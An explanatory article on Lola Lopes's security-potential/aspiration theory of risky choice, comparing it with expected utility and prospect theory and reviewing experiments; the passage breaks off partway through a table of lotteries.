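# Lola Lopes's security-potential/aspiration theory of risky choice

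## Security, potential and aspiration: the theory and the choices that prompted it

Security-potential/aspiration theory, or SP/A theory, is a psychological theory of how people choose among risks. According to the theory, people weigh an option's bad results against its good ones, giving more weight to one or the other depending on their temperament. They also consider how likely the option is to bring them a result they want or need. The psychologist Lola Lopes set out the theory in *Between Hope and Fear* (1986), a University of Wisconsin technical report and the preprint of a chapter with the same title (Lopes, 1987). She offered it as a replacement for a much older explanation of the same choices.

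### Expected utility and risk aversion

In this literature, a lottery is any option that can be described by its possible outcomes and their probabilities, such as a raffle ticket, a crop or an investment. Machina (1990) recounts in *Choice Under Uncertainty* that seventeenth-century mathematicians took a lottery's attractiveness to be its expected value, which is the sum of its payoffs, each multiplied by its probability. By this rule, an even chance of $2,000 or nothing is worth as much as a certain $1,000, but most people would rather have the certain $1,000.

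Daniel Bernoulli's repair, in 1738, was to replace the amounts of money with utilities, numbers that stand for how much each amount is worth to the person who gets it. Expected utility is the probability-weighted average of those numbers. For outcomes x₁ to xₙ with probabilities p₁ to pₙ:

expected utility = p₁u(x₁) + p₂u(x₂) + … + pₙu(xₙ)

If each extra dollar adds less utility than the one before, the utility curve flattens as it rises, and this shape alone produces caution. If utility is the square root of the dollar amount, for example, the utility of $1,000 is about 31.6 and that of $2,000 about 44.7, so the second thousand adds only 13.1. A 50% chance of $2,000, with nothing otherwise, has the same expected value as a sure $1,000, but its expected utility is half of 44.7, or 22.4, compared with 31.6 for the sure sum. Someone with this utility function would prefer any sure sum above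 $500 to the gamble. Economists use the term risk aversion for the preference for a sure amount over a gamble of the same expected value.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022) calls expected utility the prevailing theory of instrumental rationality, or how people should choose means to their ends. Economists and psychologists have also used it to explain what people actually do, and Lopes attacked this second use.

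### The complaint about perception

Nothing in the square-root calculation represents danger or a wish to avoid it. The cautious chooser experiences the second thousand dollars as smaller than the first. Lopes wrote that risk-averse behavior in Bernoulli's theory has "neither to do with risk nor with aversion". It is the same kind of effect as the step from one pound to two feeling larger than the step from ten to eleven. Bernoulli's curve reappeared a century later as Fechner's general law of sensation. Lopes called such theories psychophysical, after the branch of psychology that relates physical magnitudes to felt ones.

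She extended the charge to prospect theory, which Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky published in 1979. They measured outcomes as gains and losses from a reference point, bent the curve one way for gains and the other way for losses, and replaced probabilities with decision weights. These changes let them account for choices that a Bernoullian curve predicts wrongly. Many people, for instance, would rather face an 80% chance of losing $4,000 than a certain loss of $3,000. But Kahneman and Tversky still justified their curve by analogy with brightness, loudness and temperature. Lopes listed words that have no role in psychophysical theories, including fear, hope, safety, fun and plan.

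Lopes preferred to model her work on research into achievement motivation. David McClelland had children throw rings at a peg from whatever distance they liked. Those with a strong drive to achieve tended to stand at a middle distance, where they had about a one in three chance of success and success would count as an accomplishment. McClelland attributed this to the children's goals, and he took care to rule out that they had misjudged their odds. But Lopes found his evidence thin for games of pure chance, where skill makes no difference. She wanted to explain choices by people's goals, as he had, but with the control that experimentalists had over their studies.

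A defender of expected utility can answer part of this. In the version of the theory that John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern developed in the 1940s, utility is a number that summarizes a consistent person's preferences, whether they come from fear, hope or anything else. It does not measure a sensation. Lopes knew this version, and she replied that one can always fit one curve to a cautious person and another to a bold one, but that curves fitted after the fact do not explain why the two people differ. That seems right, but it is an objection only to treating the curve as the cause of caution, not to using it as a summary.

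### Lotteries with a hundred tickets

The gambles in most experiments had two outcomes, one of them often zero. In *Some thoughts on the psychological concept of risk*, Lopes (1983) had already objected that psychologists took their whole idea of risk from such simple lotteries and neglected the goals of the person choosing. Ordinary risks have many possible outcomes. For example, the interest on a retirement account can end up almost anywhere within a range.

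So Lopes built lotteries of 100 tickets, each with ten or more different prizes and an expected value of about $100. Two of them matter most for what follows:

| Short shot: prize | Tickets | Long shot: prize | Tickets |
|---|---|---|---|
| $130 | 31 | $439 | 1 |
| $115 | 22 | $390 | 2 |
| $101 | 14 | $341 | 3 |
| $86 | 11 | $292 | 4 |
| $71 | 7 | $244 | 5 |
| $57 | 5 | $195 | 7 |
| $43 | 4 | $146 | 11 |
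| $28 | 3 | $98 | 14 |
| $13 | 2 | $49 | 22 |
| $0 | 1 | $0 | 31 |

In the "peaked" lottery, most prizes are near $100. The "rectangular" lottery has twenty prizes spread from $0 to $200, with five tickets for each. In the "bimodal" lottery, the tickets are concentrated at the two ends of that range. The "riskless" lottery pays at least $70 and at most $200. Schneider and Lopes (1985), in *Reflection in Preferences for Multioutcome Lotteries*, told their subjects that all the lotteries would pay the same on average over many plays, and that the experimenters wanted to know how people liked the chances to be spread. Because the average is the same, a preference for one lottery over another has to come from its shape.

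In *Risk and distributional inequality*, Lopes (1984) used the Lorenz curve to compare the shapes of lotteries. Economists use this graph to show how unevenly a population shares its wealth. They line people up from poorest to richest and plot the share of total wealth held by the poorest tenth, the poorest fifth, and so on. Lopes instead lined up lottery tickets from smallest prize to largest and plotted their share of the total prize money. If every ticket pays $100, the curve is a straight diagonal. The more unequal the prizes, the further the curve sags below that diagonal.

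The worst 31 tickets account for about 18% of the prize money in the short shot and none of it in the long shot. The ten best tickets account for 13% in the short shot and 34% in the long shot. The long shot's curve therefore runs below the short shot's throughout, flat at first and steep at the end. A person who wants to avoid bad results should favor the curve that stays near the diagonal at the low end, while a person who wants a chance at the big prizes should favor the one that lies far from the diagonal at the high end.

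Two curves can also cross, as they do for the riskless lottery and the short shot. The riskless lottery has both a higher minimum prize ($70 against nothing) and a higher maximum prize ($200 against $130), and both a cautious subject and a bold one chose it. Variance, the usual statistical measure of spread, cannot explain the choice, because the two lotteries have the same variance. Variance is also flawed as a measure of risk because adding a million dollars to every prize in a lottery doesn't change it, though hardly anyone would still call the lottery risky.

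Lopes used a cumulative graph because of how people talked about their choices, not because she supposed that they think in Lorenz curves. She had asked 14 graduate students from various departments to write down their reasons as they chose, so that she would not have to rely on their later recollections. One who took the short shot over the long shot mentioned "a good chance of winning $71 or more". Another wanted "greater chances of winning a little something". Both remarks concern the chance of getting at least a certain amount, whereas the two-outcome tradition would lead one to expect remarks about particular prizes and their odds. A student who preferred the long shot liked "having a shot at the top prize money", and one who turned it down for the bimodal lottery wrote that "all those zeros worry me".

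This evidence is only suggestive. Fourteen people is a small group, Lopes picked the quotations to illustrate her argument, and people are likely to count up from one end when a sheet lists prizes in order of size.

### A lasting disposition and a passing target

The theory that Lopes built on these observations has one factor that belongs to the person and one that belongs to the situation.

The personal factor is the balance between security and potential. Security is how well a lottery does in its worst outcomes, and potential is how well it does in its best ones. Lopes held that most people care mainly about security, and guessed that parents and hard experience teach them to. A minority care mainly about potential. Everyone has both motives to some degree, and the weaker one can decide a choice when the stronger doesn't favor either option. A security-minded person puts extra weight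 on the worst outcomes, and a potential-minded person on the best. *The role of aspiration level in risky choice* (Lopes and Oden, 1999) was the first paper to give the exact formula for this weighting.

The weights express what a person wants. Someone who worries about the one ticket in the short shot that pays nothing may still judge its chance correctly, at 1 in 100. Lopes thought this distinguished her weights from those of prospect theory, which she traced to quirks of perception. The difference is smaller than she suggested because, as Schneider and Lopes themselves reported, Kahneman and Tversky had defined their weights by an event's impact on an option's desirability, not merely by how likely the event seemed. The two theories disagree about where the weights come from.

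The situational factor is the aspiration level, the result that a chooser wants or needs to reach on this occasion. It depends partly on what the chooser thinks is reasonable to hope for. One student chose the peaked lottery over the short shot because he or she saw no point in accepting a ceiling of $130 when the peaked lottery had "a reasonable chance of nearing $100" and might pay more.

The aspiration level also depends on the other options available. One student chose the riskless lottery over the short shot because it guaranteed her $70, so $70 was apparently enough. But she chose a sure $100 over the same lottery, because the lottery left about an even chance of getting less. Her choices among losses shifted in the same way. She chose the short shot over the long shot, accepting a possible loss of up to $130. But she chose the long shot over a certain loss of $100, risking a loss of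 $439, because the $100 was "too hard for me to swallow".

An outside need can also set the target. A player who is behind near the end of a game may have no safe move that could still win, in which case the risky move is the sensible one. In *Tactical and strategic responsiveness in a competitive risk-taking game*, Lopes and Casey (1994) found that most subjects adjusted their risks according to whether they were winning or losing.

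An aspiration level that changes from one pair of options to the next may make the theory too flexible, because an investigator can often find a level that fits a choice someone has already made. The idea is easier to test when the experimenter fixes the target in advance. Lopes and Schneider tried to do this with cash in *Risk Preference and Aspiration Level*. In one condition, they paid $2 to everyone whose chosen lotteries yielded an average of $80 or more; in another, they paid $15 and $5 to the two highest winners only. Slightly more than half of the 89 subjects grew more cautious under the easy target and took more risk under the hard one. The rest did not respond to the targets.

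Lopes's example from outside the laboratory was the subsistence farmer. Food crops have a steady but low expected return, while cash crops pay more on average but are less dependable. Agricultural economists have modeled the farmer's choice between them in many ways, and Lopes read all their models as versions of one rule, which they call safety first. The farmer first provides for the household's food and next season's seed, then plants cash crops on the remaining land. The household's needs set the aspiration level, and the farmer accepts the risks of the market only once those needs are met.

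The same rule can recommend a gamble. Suppose a family needs ten sacks of grain, but its whole plot, sown with food, will yield only eight. Planting only food is certain to fall short, so a cash crop with a one-in-three chance of paying for ten sacks is the better way to reach the target. This fits Kunreuther and Wright's observation, cited by Lopes, that the poorest farmers sometimes give as large a share of their land to cash crops as the richest do. Conventional economic theory would not predict this, because it treats risk-taking as something for those who can afford it.

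### Why gains and losses come apart

Lopes used a hypothetical risk-averse person to show how security and aspiration combine. This person wants to win at least $50 or, when the lotteries involve losses, to lose no more than $50. (A loss lottery is one of the lotteries above with a minus sign in front of every prize.) Lopes took the chance of reaching the target directly from the lottery tickets. She then assigned hypothetical security scores by ranking the seven options from safest to least safe and spacing the scores evenly from 1 down to 0, allowing a tie where two lotteries have nearly identical worst outcomes. She multiplied each option's security score by its chance of reaching the target, reasoning that people reject an option that is bad on either count.

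| Option | Gains: chance of $50 or more | Security | Product | Losses: chance of losing $50 or less | Security | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sure $100 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.000 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.000 |
| Riskless | 1.00 | 0.83 | 0.830 | 0.00 | 0.58 | 0.000 |
| Short shot | 0.90 | 0.58 | 0.522 | 0.10 | 0.83 | 0.083 |
| Peaked | 0.90 | 0.58 | 0.522 | 0.10 | 0.58 | 0.058 |
| Rectangular | 0.75 | 0.33 | 0.248 | 0.25 | 0.33 | 0.083 |
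| Bimodal | 0.60 | 0.17 | 0.102 | 0.40 | 0.17 | 0.068 |
| Long shot | 0.47 | 0.00 | 0.000 | 0.53 | 0.00 | 0.000 |

For gains, the two factors favor the same lotteries. In the short shot, 90 tickets pay $50 or more, so its product is 0.90 × 0.58, or about 0.52. In the long shot, which is also the least secure option, only 47 tickets pay that much. A lottery with few poor tickets does well on both factors, so the products fall steadily from the sure thing to the long shot.

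For losses, security and aspiration conflict. A certain loss of $100 is the most secure option, since nothing worse can happen, but it offers no chance of losing $50 or less, so its product is 1.00 × 0 = 0. The long shot has the best chance of a small loss, 0.53, but the worst security. Because every lottery loses $100 on average, a good chance of losing little has to come with some chance of losing a great deal, and a guarantee against large losses makes a moderate loss nearly certain. The short shot and the rectangular lottery, in the middle of the table, are tolerable on both counts and have the highest product, 0.083.

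The zeros in the loss column are not equally reliable. The sure loss scores zero because it cannot meet the target, whatever the security scores. The long shot scores zero only because Lopes started her security scale there. If the scale ran from 0.2 to 1 instead, the long shot would rise to about 0.11, ahead of the short shot, and the bimodal lottery would become the highest scorer at about 0.13. The hump in the middle would remain, but its exact peak means little. Lopes therefore compared the overall pattern, rather than the individual numbers, with students' choices.

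The target matters more. If the same cautious person were resigned to losing $100, the sure loss would always meet the target and score 1.00. Under the theory, therefore, cautious people have a reason to gamble on losses only when they still hope to lose less than the sure amount.

In Lopes's view, cautious and risk-seeking people make the same calculation with different values. For a risk-seeking person, she replaced security with potential and assumed more ambitious targets, winning at least $80 or losing at most $20. For losses, the long shot is then best on both potential and aspiration. For gains, the two factors conflict. The sure $100 is certain to meet the $80 target but has no potential, so it scores zero. The long shot meets the target on only 47 tickets but still ranks first, with a score of 0.47.

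## The formula and where it breaks with expected utility

In the 1980s, Lopes multiplied chances of success by placeholder security scores that she had spaced evenly by hand. In *The role of aspiration level in risky choice*, she and Gregg Oden replaced these with a formula that computes a score, called the SP (security-potential) criterion, from the lottery. The A criterion, the chance of reaching the aspiration level, remains separate.

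### Weighting the steps

The formula uses decumulative probability, the probability of getting a given outcome or a better one. In the short shot, 99 of the 100 tickets pay at least $13, 97 pay at least $28, and 31 pay the full $130. One can therefore calculate the lottery's expected value in steps. The first $13 has probability 0.99, the next $15 has probability 0.97, and so on up to the last $15, which has probability 0.31. Multiplying each amount by its probability and adding the results gives $99.84, the same as the ordinary average.

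Lopes and Oden kept the steps but passed each decumulative probability D through a function h. For outcomes v₁ to vₙ, ordered from worst to best:

SP = h(D₁)v₁ + h(D₂)(v₂ − v₁) + … + h(Dₙ)(vₙ − vₙ₋₁)

h(D) = w·D^(qs+1) + (1 − w)·[1 − (1 − D)^(qp+1)]

The number w, between 0 and 1, sets the balance between security and potential. The exponents qs and qp set how strongly each motive distorts the probabilities. If both are zero, h(D) equals D and the SP score is the expected value.

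Whole-number exponents have a simple interpretation. With qs = 2, the security term is D³, the chance that three independent draws from the lottery all reach a given amount. A purely security-minded person (w = 1) therefore scores a lottery by the expected value of the lowest of three draws, and a purely potential-minded person (w = 0) with qp = 2 scores it by the expected value of the highest.

The table applies these exponents to the short shot and the long shot. The values of w are illustrations, not estimates from data.

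| Pattern | w | h(0.01) | h(0.50) | h(0.99) | SP, short shot | SP, long shot |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Security-minded | 1 | 0.000001 | 0.125 | 0.970 | 71.7 | 23.7 |
| Cautiously hopeful | 0.6 | 0.012 | 0.425 | 0.982 | 92.2 | 92.0 |
| Evenly balanced | 0.5 | 0.015 | 0.500 | 0.985 | 97.3 | 109.1 |
| Potential-minded | 0 | 0.030 | 0.875 | 0.999999 | 122.9 | 194.5 |

The h(0.01) column gives the weight on the best hundredth of a lottery, and 1 − h(0.99) is the weight on the worst hundredth. The evenly balanced person gives each a weight of about 0.015, which leaves the outcomes in between with less total weight than their probability. With w at 0.6, the worst hundredth gets a weight of 0.018 and the best gets 0.012.

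Lopes called this lopsided pattern cautiously hopeful and thought it typical of the average person. *Dual Criteria Decisions* (Andersen, Harrison and colleagues, 2012) quotes a 1995 passage in which she described someone basically security-minded who "would consider potential when security differences were small". Only some mixtures of the two motives have this shape. With qp = 2, the very best outcomes get extra weight only if w is below two-thirds.

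The outcomes enter the formula as plain dollars, without a Bernoullian utility curve. Lopes and Oden suspected that utility flattens a little over very large sums, such as state lottery jackpots, but for narrower ranges they preferred to ignore the curvature and let h account for people's caution.

### The chance of success

The cautiously hopeful person in the table is almost indifferent between the two lotteries, so the aspiration level can decide the choice. In its simplest form, the A criterion is the decumulative probability at the target, meaning the chance of winning at least that much. With Lopes's $50 target, this probability is 0.90 for the short shot and 0.47 for the long shot, so the criterion favors the short shot. With a $150 target, it favors the long shot, because 22 of the long shot's tickets pay at least that much and none of the short shot's do.

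A prize can partly satisfy the aspiration. Andersen and colleagues multiply each prize's probability by a number between 0 and 1 that represents how far the prize satisfies the aspiration, then add the results. Oden and Lopes had proposed a similar gradation in 1997 using fuzzy set theory, in which something can partly belong to a set.

Lopes was less definite about how the two criteria combine. In 1995 she suggested that the overall score might be multiplicative or a weighted average of SP and A, with weights that depend on the situation. The 1999 paper used a multiplicative form, like her hypothetical scores of the 1980s. The choice of rule matters most for an option with no chance of reaching the target. Its overall score is zero under a multiplicative rule, but under a weighted average a high enough SP score can offset the zero on A.

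Lopes saw a drawback in both rules. Any rule that gives each option one fixed score must produce transitive preferences, meaning that if the first option beats the second and the second beats the third, the first beats the third. Amos Tversky's subjects in 1969 did not always choose this way. *The Priority Heuristic* (Brandstätter, Gigerenzer and Hertwig, 2006) reprints his averages for five gambles running from a 29% chance of $5.00 to a 46% chance of $4.00. In each neighboring pair, most choices went to the gamble with the larger prize. But when the first and last gambles were paired, 63% of choices went to the 46% chance of $4.00.

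Andersen and colleagues prefer to treat choices as a mixture of two processes. The SP criterion produces each choice with some probability, and otherwise the A criterion does. The investigator estimates that probability from data. This avoids adding dollars to probabilities. But if the probability stays fixed and nothing else adds noise, the majority choice follows the more likely process, so a mixture does not by itself explain Tversky's cycles.

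Aspiration can also act as a constraint. *Hope, Fear, and Aspiration* (He, 2010) presents an investment model, which He developed with Xunyu Zhou, in which the investor rules out every portfolio whose chance of reaching the target is below some minimum, then picks the remaining portfolio with the best rank-weighted score. If the minimum were an 80% chance of $50, the investor would reject the long shot however large its top prize. He and Zhou found that raising the target makes the best portfolio more like a lottery ticket, paying much more in good markets than in others.

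### Rank-dependent utility and cumulative prospect theory

The SP criterion belongs to a family of theories called rank-dependent utility, in which an outcome's weight depends on its rank as well as its probability. According to *Diversification Preferences in the Theory of Choice* (2015), the economist John Quiggin first derived such a theory from axioms in 1982, and one of its attractions was that it could account for the same person buying both lottery tickets and insurance. Lopes saw nothing puzzling about wanting both because, as she wrote, lottery tickets cost a dollar and insurance helps people sleep.

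In these theories, an outcome's weight is the difference between two values of the weighting function:

weight of outcome i = h(Dᵢ) − h(Dᵢ₊₁)

The security-minded person in the table gives the short shot's single $0 ticket a weight of 1 − 0.970, or 0.030, which is three times its probability. If the same ticket paid $200, it would be the best in the lottery and have a weight of one in a million. The economist Menahem Yaari studied the version with linear utility in 1987, and Andersen and colleagues point out that the SP criterion is formally identical to it. Lopes arrived at hers from her subjects' choices and stated reasons.

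Weighting by rank solved a problem in the original prospect theory, which transformed each probability separately. Brandstätter and colleagues illustrate the problem with a lottery that pays $0, $10, $20 and so on up to $190, each with a 5% chance. Prospect theory gives small probabilities extra weight, so every outcome here would get extra weight. If each 5% counted as 8%, the weights would total 1.6, and a lottery worth $95 on average would seem worth $152. But 28 of 30 people preferred a sure $95 to the lottery. Rank-dependent weights always total 1, so giving some outcomes extra weight means giving others less.

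Tversky and Kahneman (1992), in *Advances in Prospect Theory*, adopted the cumulative method. Cumulative prospect theory keeps the reference point and applies separate weighting functions to gains and losses. It values a gain of x at x^α and a loss of the same size at −λx^β. Their estimates put α and β at 0.88, which bends both curves slightly, and λ at 2.25, which makes a loss count for more than twice an equal gain. Their weighting function for gains is

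w(p) = p^γ / [p^γ + (1 − p)^γ]^(1/γ)

With Tversky and Kahneman's estimate of 0.61 for γ, a 1% chance of the best prize has a weight of about 0.055, compared with 0.012 for the cautiously hopeful person above. Their curve has the same general shape as Lopes and Oden's, and Andersen and colleagues use it instead.

The theories differ more in how they explain risk-taking over losses. In cumulative prospect theory, it comes from the bend in the value curve and from the weights. In Lopes's theory, a cautious person gambles on losses because of the aspiration level, so changing that level should alter the choice even when the reference point stays the same.

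Rieger (2010) showed in *SP/A and CPT* that SP/A and cumulative prospect theory are "mathematically very similar" in a suitable framework, despite their different psychological principles. The weighted-average rule suggests why. Adding a multiple of the chance of success, D, to the SP score is much like adding a bonus to every outcome at or above the target. The value curve then jumps at the aspiration level, whereas Tversky and Kahneman's has a kink at the reference point. The one difference is that the A criterion multiplies the bonus by D, while a rank-dependent theory would multiply it by h(D).

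The theories are so similar in form that they are hard to tell apart from a single set of choices. They are still not interchangeable, because they give different reasons for where the special point lies and when it should move.

### Two ways to reverse a preference

Von Neumann and Morgenstern derived their version of expected utility from a few axioms about preferences. The important one here is independence, which requires that mixing two options with the same third option, in the same proportion, leaves the preference between them unchanged. Expected utility satisfies this axiom because it weights each outcome's utility in direct proportion to its probability. A function h that transforms probabilities nonlinearly does not preserve that proportionality.

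Suppose the cautiously hopeful person from the table has no aspiration level and must choose between a sure $3,000 and an 80% chance of $4,000. The sure sum scores 3,000 and the gamble scores 2,816, because h(0.8) is 0.704, so the person prefers the sure sum. If each option is instead available with only a 25% chance, and pays nothing otherwise, the choice is between a 25% chance of $3,000, which scores about 722, and a 20% chance of $4,000, which scores 800. The person now prefers the chance of $4,000. Researchers call this reversal the common-ratio effect, since the ratio of the two probabilities is the same in both choices. Prelec notes in *The Probability Weighting Function* that Kahneman and Tversky had explained the effect by a similar nonlinear weighting of probabilities.

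The product rule violates independence even when h does not distort the probabilities. Suppose h(D) = D, so that SP is expected value, and the target is $50. The numbers below are made up for illustration and do not come from Lopes's experiments.

| Option | Expected value | Chance of $50 or more | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sure $60 | 60 | 1.00 | 60.00 |
| Even chance of $200 or nothing | 100 | 0.50 | 50.00 |
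| 10% sure $60, 90% sure $50 | 51 | 1.00 | 51.00 |
| 10% the even chance, 90% sure $50 | 55 | 0.95 | 52.25 |

The sure $60 ranks above the gamble, but after each is mixed with a sure $50, the mixture containing the gamble ranks higher. Mixing reduces the gamble's disadvantage in the chance of reaching the target from 50 percentage points to 5, and its advantage in expected value from $40 to $4. Under expected utility, the relative weight of these two differences would stay the same. Under the product rule, it changes with the mixture, because a percentage point of success adds more to the score when the expected value is higher.

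A weighted average does not have this flaw. If certain success is worth an extra $100, the sure $60 scores 160 and the gamble scores 150. After mixing, the scores are 151 and 150. The gap shrinks to a tenth of its size, as it should, and the order stays the same.

### Targets that stay put

Maximizing the chance of reaching a target is consistent with the axioms of expected utility when the target is fixed, although Lopes held that it violates them. If every outcome at or above the target has a utility of 1 and every outcome below it has a utility of 0, a lottery's expected utility equals its probability of reaching the target. *Utility-Probability Duality* calls this step function an aspiration utility function and connects it with Herbert Simon's 1955 idea that people simplify decisions by sorting outcomes into satisfactory and unsatisfactory.

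Enrico Diecidue and Jeroen van de Ven proved a more general result in *Aspiration Level, Probability of Success and Failure, and Expected Utility* (2008). They modeled a person who cares about both expected utility and the overall probabilities of success and failure. Adding these probabilities to expected utility is equivalent to using ordinary expected utility with a utility function that jumps at the aspiration level. The weighted average with the $100 bonus is a simple case of this.

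A jump at the target is compatible with von Neumann and Morgenstern's continuity axiom, which concerns small changes in probability, not in money. A person may care a great deal about the difference between $49.99 and $50 and still satisfy it. The pure step function is strange because it makes $50 and $5 million equally good. Lopes's theory avoids this by keeping the SP criterion alongside the target.

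Targets that change with the available options are harder to reconcile with the axioms. Suppose someone cares only about reaching a target. If the target is $50, they prefer a 90% chance of $50 to a 60% chance of $100. If a sure $70 is then added and the target rises to $70, much as Lopes's students adjusted their hopes to the alternatives in front of them, the sure $70 becomes the best option. The 60% chance of $100 also becomes better than the 90% chance of $50, because $50 no longer counts as success. No single utility function over money can rank these two gambles both ways.

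A defender of expected utility could describe the outcomes more finely, so that $50 won after turning down a sure $70 is a different outcome from $50 alone. This restores consistency, but if every change in the available options creates new outcomes, almost no pattern of choice can contradict the theory.

The theory conflicts with expected utility when h transforms the probabilities nonlinearly, when the security-potential and aspiration criteria are multiplied together, or when the aspiration level depends on which options are available. Wanting to reach a fixed aspiration level does not by itself create a conflict.

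### One bet or a hundred

The economist Paul Samuelson made the best-known charge of irrationality against choices of this kind. In 1963 he described a colleague who refused an even chance of winning $200 or losing $100, but said he would accept a hundred such bets. Samuelson argued that this was inconsistent if the colleague would refuse the single bet at any level of wealth the series could bring him to. After ninety-nine bets, he would refuse the hundredth, so he should prefer a series of ninety-nine to a series of a hundred. The same reasoning applies to the ninety-ninth bet and each one before it, so he should refuse the whole series.

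Lopes replied in *Decision Making in the Short Run* (1981) that long-run averages do not settle a choice that someone makes once or a few times, and she returned to the subject in *When Time Is of the Essence* (1996). The bet is worth $50 on average, but a single play would leave the colleague either $200 richer or $100 poorer, with an even chance of each. Over a hundred bets, he would gain $5,000 on average, and his chance of finishing behind would be only about 1 in 2,300. Someone who dislikes finishing behind can reasonably treat the two offers differently.

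His answers can even satisfy expected utility, if his target stays where it was at the start. Suppose avoiding an overall loss is worth an extra $500 to him. Refusing the single bet scores 500, and taking it scores 50 plus half of 500, or 300, so he refuses. The hundred bets score about 5,500, so he accepts. Samuelson's proof does not apply to him because he would not refuse the single bet at every level of wealth. Once he is a few hundred dollars ahead, one more bet cannot put him behind, so he would take it. If he instead reset his target after every bet, so that any new loss felt like failure, he would refuse each one and Samuelson's criticism would apply.

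Lopes's reply works against the argument that maximizing expected value does best in the long run, but not against the axiomatic case for expected utility, which does not depend on repetition. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms are about preferences among lotteries that a person may face only once, and anyone whose preferences satisfy them chooses as if maximizing expected utility. To avoid that conclusion, Lopes needed a reason to reject an axiom, and the obvious candidate is independence.

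The argument for keeping independence concerns what happens as a risk unfolds. Suppose someone using the product rule faces a draw with a 90% chance of paying $50 and a 10% chance of offering a choice between $60 and the even chance of $200. Asked beforehand, he commits to the gamble, because that plan scores 52.25 and planning to take the $60 scores 51. If the draw then brings up the choice and he scores the options afresh, he prefers the $60. He would pay almost $10 to switch, leaving him with little more than $50 when he could have had the $60 without paying anything.

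He could avoid this embarrassment by foreseeing his change of mind and choosing the $60 from the start, or by sticking to the plan. He could justify sticking to it on the grounds that he had accepted a 5% chance of missing his target over the whole arrangement, and the draw gave him no reason to reconsider. The investor in He and Zhou's model faces the same difficulty, because distorting the probabilities makes plans inconsistent over time. They handle it by having the investor choose the whole distribution of final wealth at the outset, which assumes that the investor will keep to it. Whether a rational person must obey the independence axiom therefore depends on whether risks that have already passed without incident may still count in a later choice. The axiom's defenders say they may not, and Lopes's point about short runs does not address their objection.

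## Experiments and field data on the theory

### Cautious and bold people

Lopes's worked example implies that, as lotteries go from the sure thing to the long shot, a cautious person should like them less and less when they pay gains, but should like the middle ones best when they bring losses. Testing this prediction requires a way to tell cautious people from bold ones.

In her early experiments, Lopes sorted her subjects by how often they took a sure thing when offered one. She classed those who took it at least 8 times out of 10 as risk-averse and those who took it 3 times or fewer as risk-seeking. Security predicted the first group's preferences almost perfectly, and potential predicted most of the second group's. In *Reflection in Preferences Under Risk*, Schneider and Lopes (1986) compared 30 risk-averse and 30 risk-seeking students, selected beforehand, on 10 gain options and 10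 loss options. The risk-averse students' preferences declined steadily for gains and formed an inverted U for losses, as Lopes expected. The risk seekers' pattern was roughly the mirror image, with an orderly trend for losses and a more complicated one for gains.

Choices among losses are more informative than choices among gains, because people selected for caution will almost inevitably prefer safe gains, but their caution does not determine how they will choose among losses. If their utility curve were concave for both gains and losses, they should like the sure loss best and the long shot least. If it were convex for losses, as in prospect theory, they should like the long shot best, because a convex curve favors the lottery with the most widely spread outcomes when the average loss is the same. Neither curve alone would lead them to like a lottery of intermediate risk best.

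Prospect theory also has decision weights, which can give a small chance of a large loss more influence and so make the long shot less attractive. But Schneider and Lopes argued in their 1985 report that the curve and the weights together could not adequately account for their data. The curve alone could describe only the orderly choices, which were those of cautious people among gains and bold people among losses. They also found that the switch in preferences between gains and losses, which Kahneman and Tversky had reported for simple gambles, was weak and irregular for lotteries with many outcomes. They were criticizing the 1979 version of prospect theory, which Tversky and Kahneman later revised by adding weights that depend on rank.

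SP/A theory can reproduce all four patterns, but partly because the investigator is free to choose security scores and aspiration levels that suit them.

### Moving the target

Changing the target while keeping the options the same gives a sharper test. In their cash experiment, Lopes and Schneider compared the easy and hard targets with a neutral condition that paid nothing. The theory does not explain why the targets strongly affected some subjects but had no effect on nearly half. The small prizes may be part of the reason.

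The subjects who did respond also had an ordinary financial motive to take more risk, because a steady lottery was unlikely to earn them the $15 when only the two highest winners were paid.

Sokołowska, Ducal and Chlebowska (2012) assigned targets to their participants in *Aspiracje a ocena ryzyka i wybór*, a Polish paper on aspirations, risk judgments and choice. In their first experiment, 72 employees of a high-tech company imagined that they had won 100,000 złoty and were investing it in shares. Half were told they needed a 10% return to pay for an attractive trip abroad, and the other half were told they needed 20%. They first chose between a steady share and a volatile one with nearly the same expected value. Of the 36 people with the 10% target, 15 chose the volatile share, compared with 24 of the 36 with the 20% target.

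The employees then chose between the same volatile share and another that they rated as slightly less risky. In the low-target group, 13 of the 15 who had taken the volatile share took it again, while 16 of the 21 who had played safe chose the less risky one. In the high-target group, the first choice did not predict the second. This is what one would expect from Lopes's division between disposition and situation. Choosing the volatile share reveals a taste for risk when the target is low, but a cautious person may also choose it to reach a high target. The groups were small, and the investments were imaginary.

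The second experiment used 93 bridge players who competed in regional and national tournaments. They imagined entering the second half of a knockout match either 35 points ahead or 35 points behind. For each of six deals, they chose between a contract that experts considered certain to succeed and a harder one worth more points. The trailing players chose the harder contract more often in all six deals, and the difference was statistically significant in three. In the first deal, 31% of the trailing players chose it, compared with 5% of the leading players.

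Expected utility theory can also explain these choices. Points in a knockout match matter only for winning it, so a player who assigned a utility of 1 to winning and 0 to losing would also take more risk when behind. Prospect theory can explain them too, if the target serves as the reference point and anything below it feels like a loss. Heath, Larrick and Wu gave this explanation for an experiment that Sokołowska and colleagues cite. The share of people who preferred a risky option to a sure payment rose from 24% to 47% when they had a definite goal that the sure payment would not meet.

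The Polish experiments also distinguished between choosing a risk and judging it. On a scale from 0 to 7, the employees rated the volatile share's risk at an average of 5.03 with the low target and 4.97 with the high one. Leading and trailing bridge players gave similar estimates of their chances of success in five of the six deals. The bridge evidence is weaker because each player estimated the chances of only the contract he or she had chosen.

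Lopes had found that a different kind of target, a price, could change judgments of risk. When she asked which of two lotteries was riskier, her subjects nearly always chose the one with the worse low outcomes, but they divided about evenly between the riskless lottery and the short shot. When she asked which would be riskier to pay $100 for, almost all of them chose the riskless lottery, which has a good chance of returning much less than $100. The two results are compatible if people treat a price as part of the risk they are judging and a trip abroad as a reason to accept that risk.

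Aristidou, Giga and colleagues (2025), in *Aspirational utility and investment behavior*, created a target without changing what subjects could earn. They recruited 126 university students and had each one choose a charity. If a student's winnings reached a stated threshold, the experimenters gave the charity $25. The lotteries on each menu had the same average and standard deviation but differed in whether the less likely result was good or bad.

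One menu, for example, had these three lotteries:

| Lottery | Chance of reaching $11 | Chance of reaching $13 | Chance of reaching $15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% chance of $12, 10% chance of $2 | 90% | 0% | 0% |
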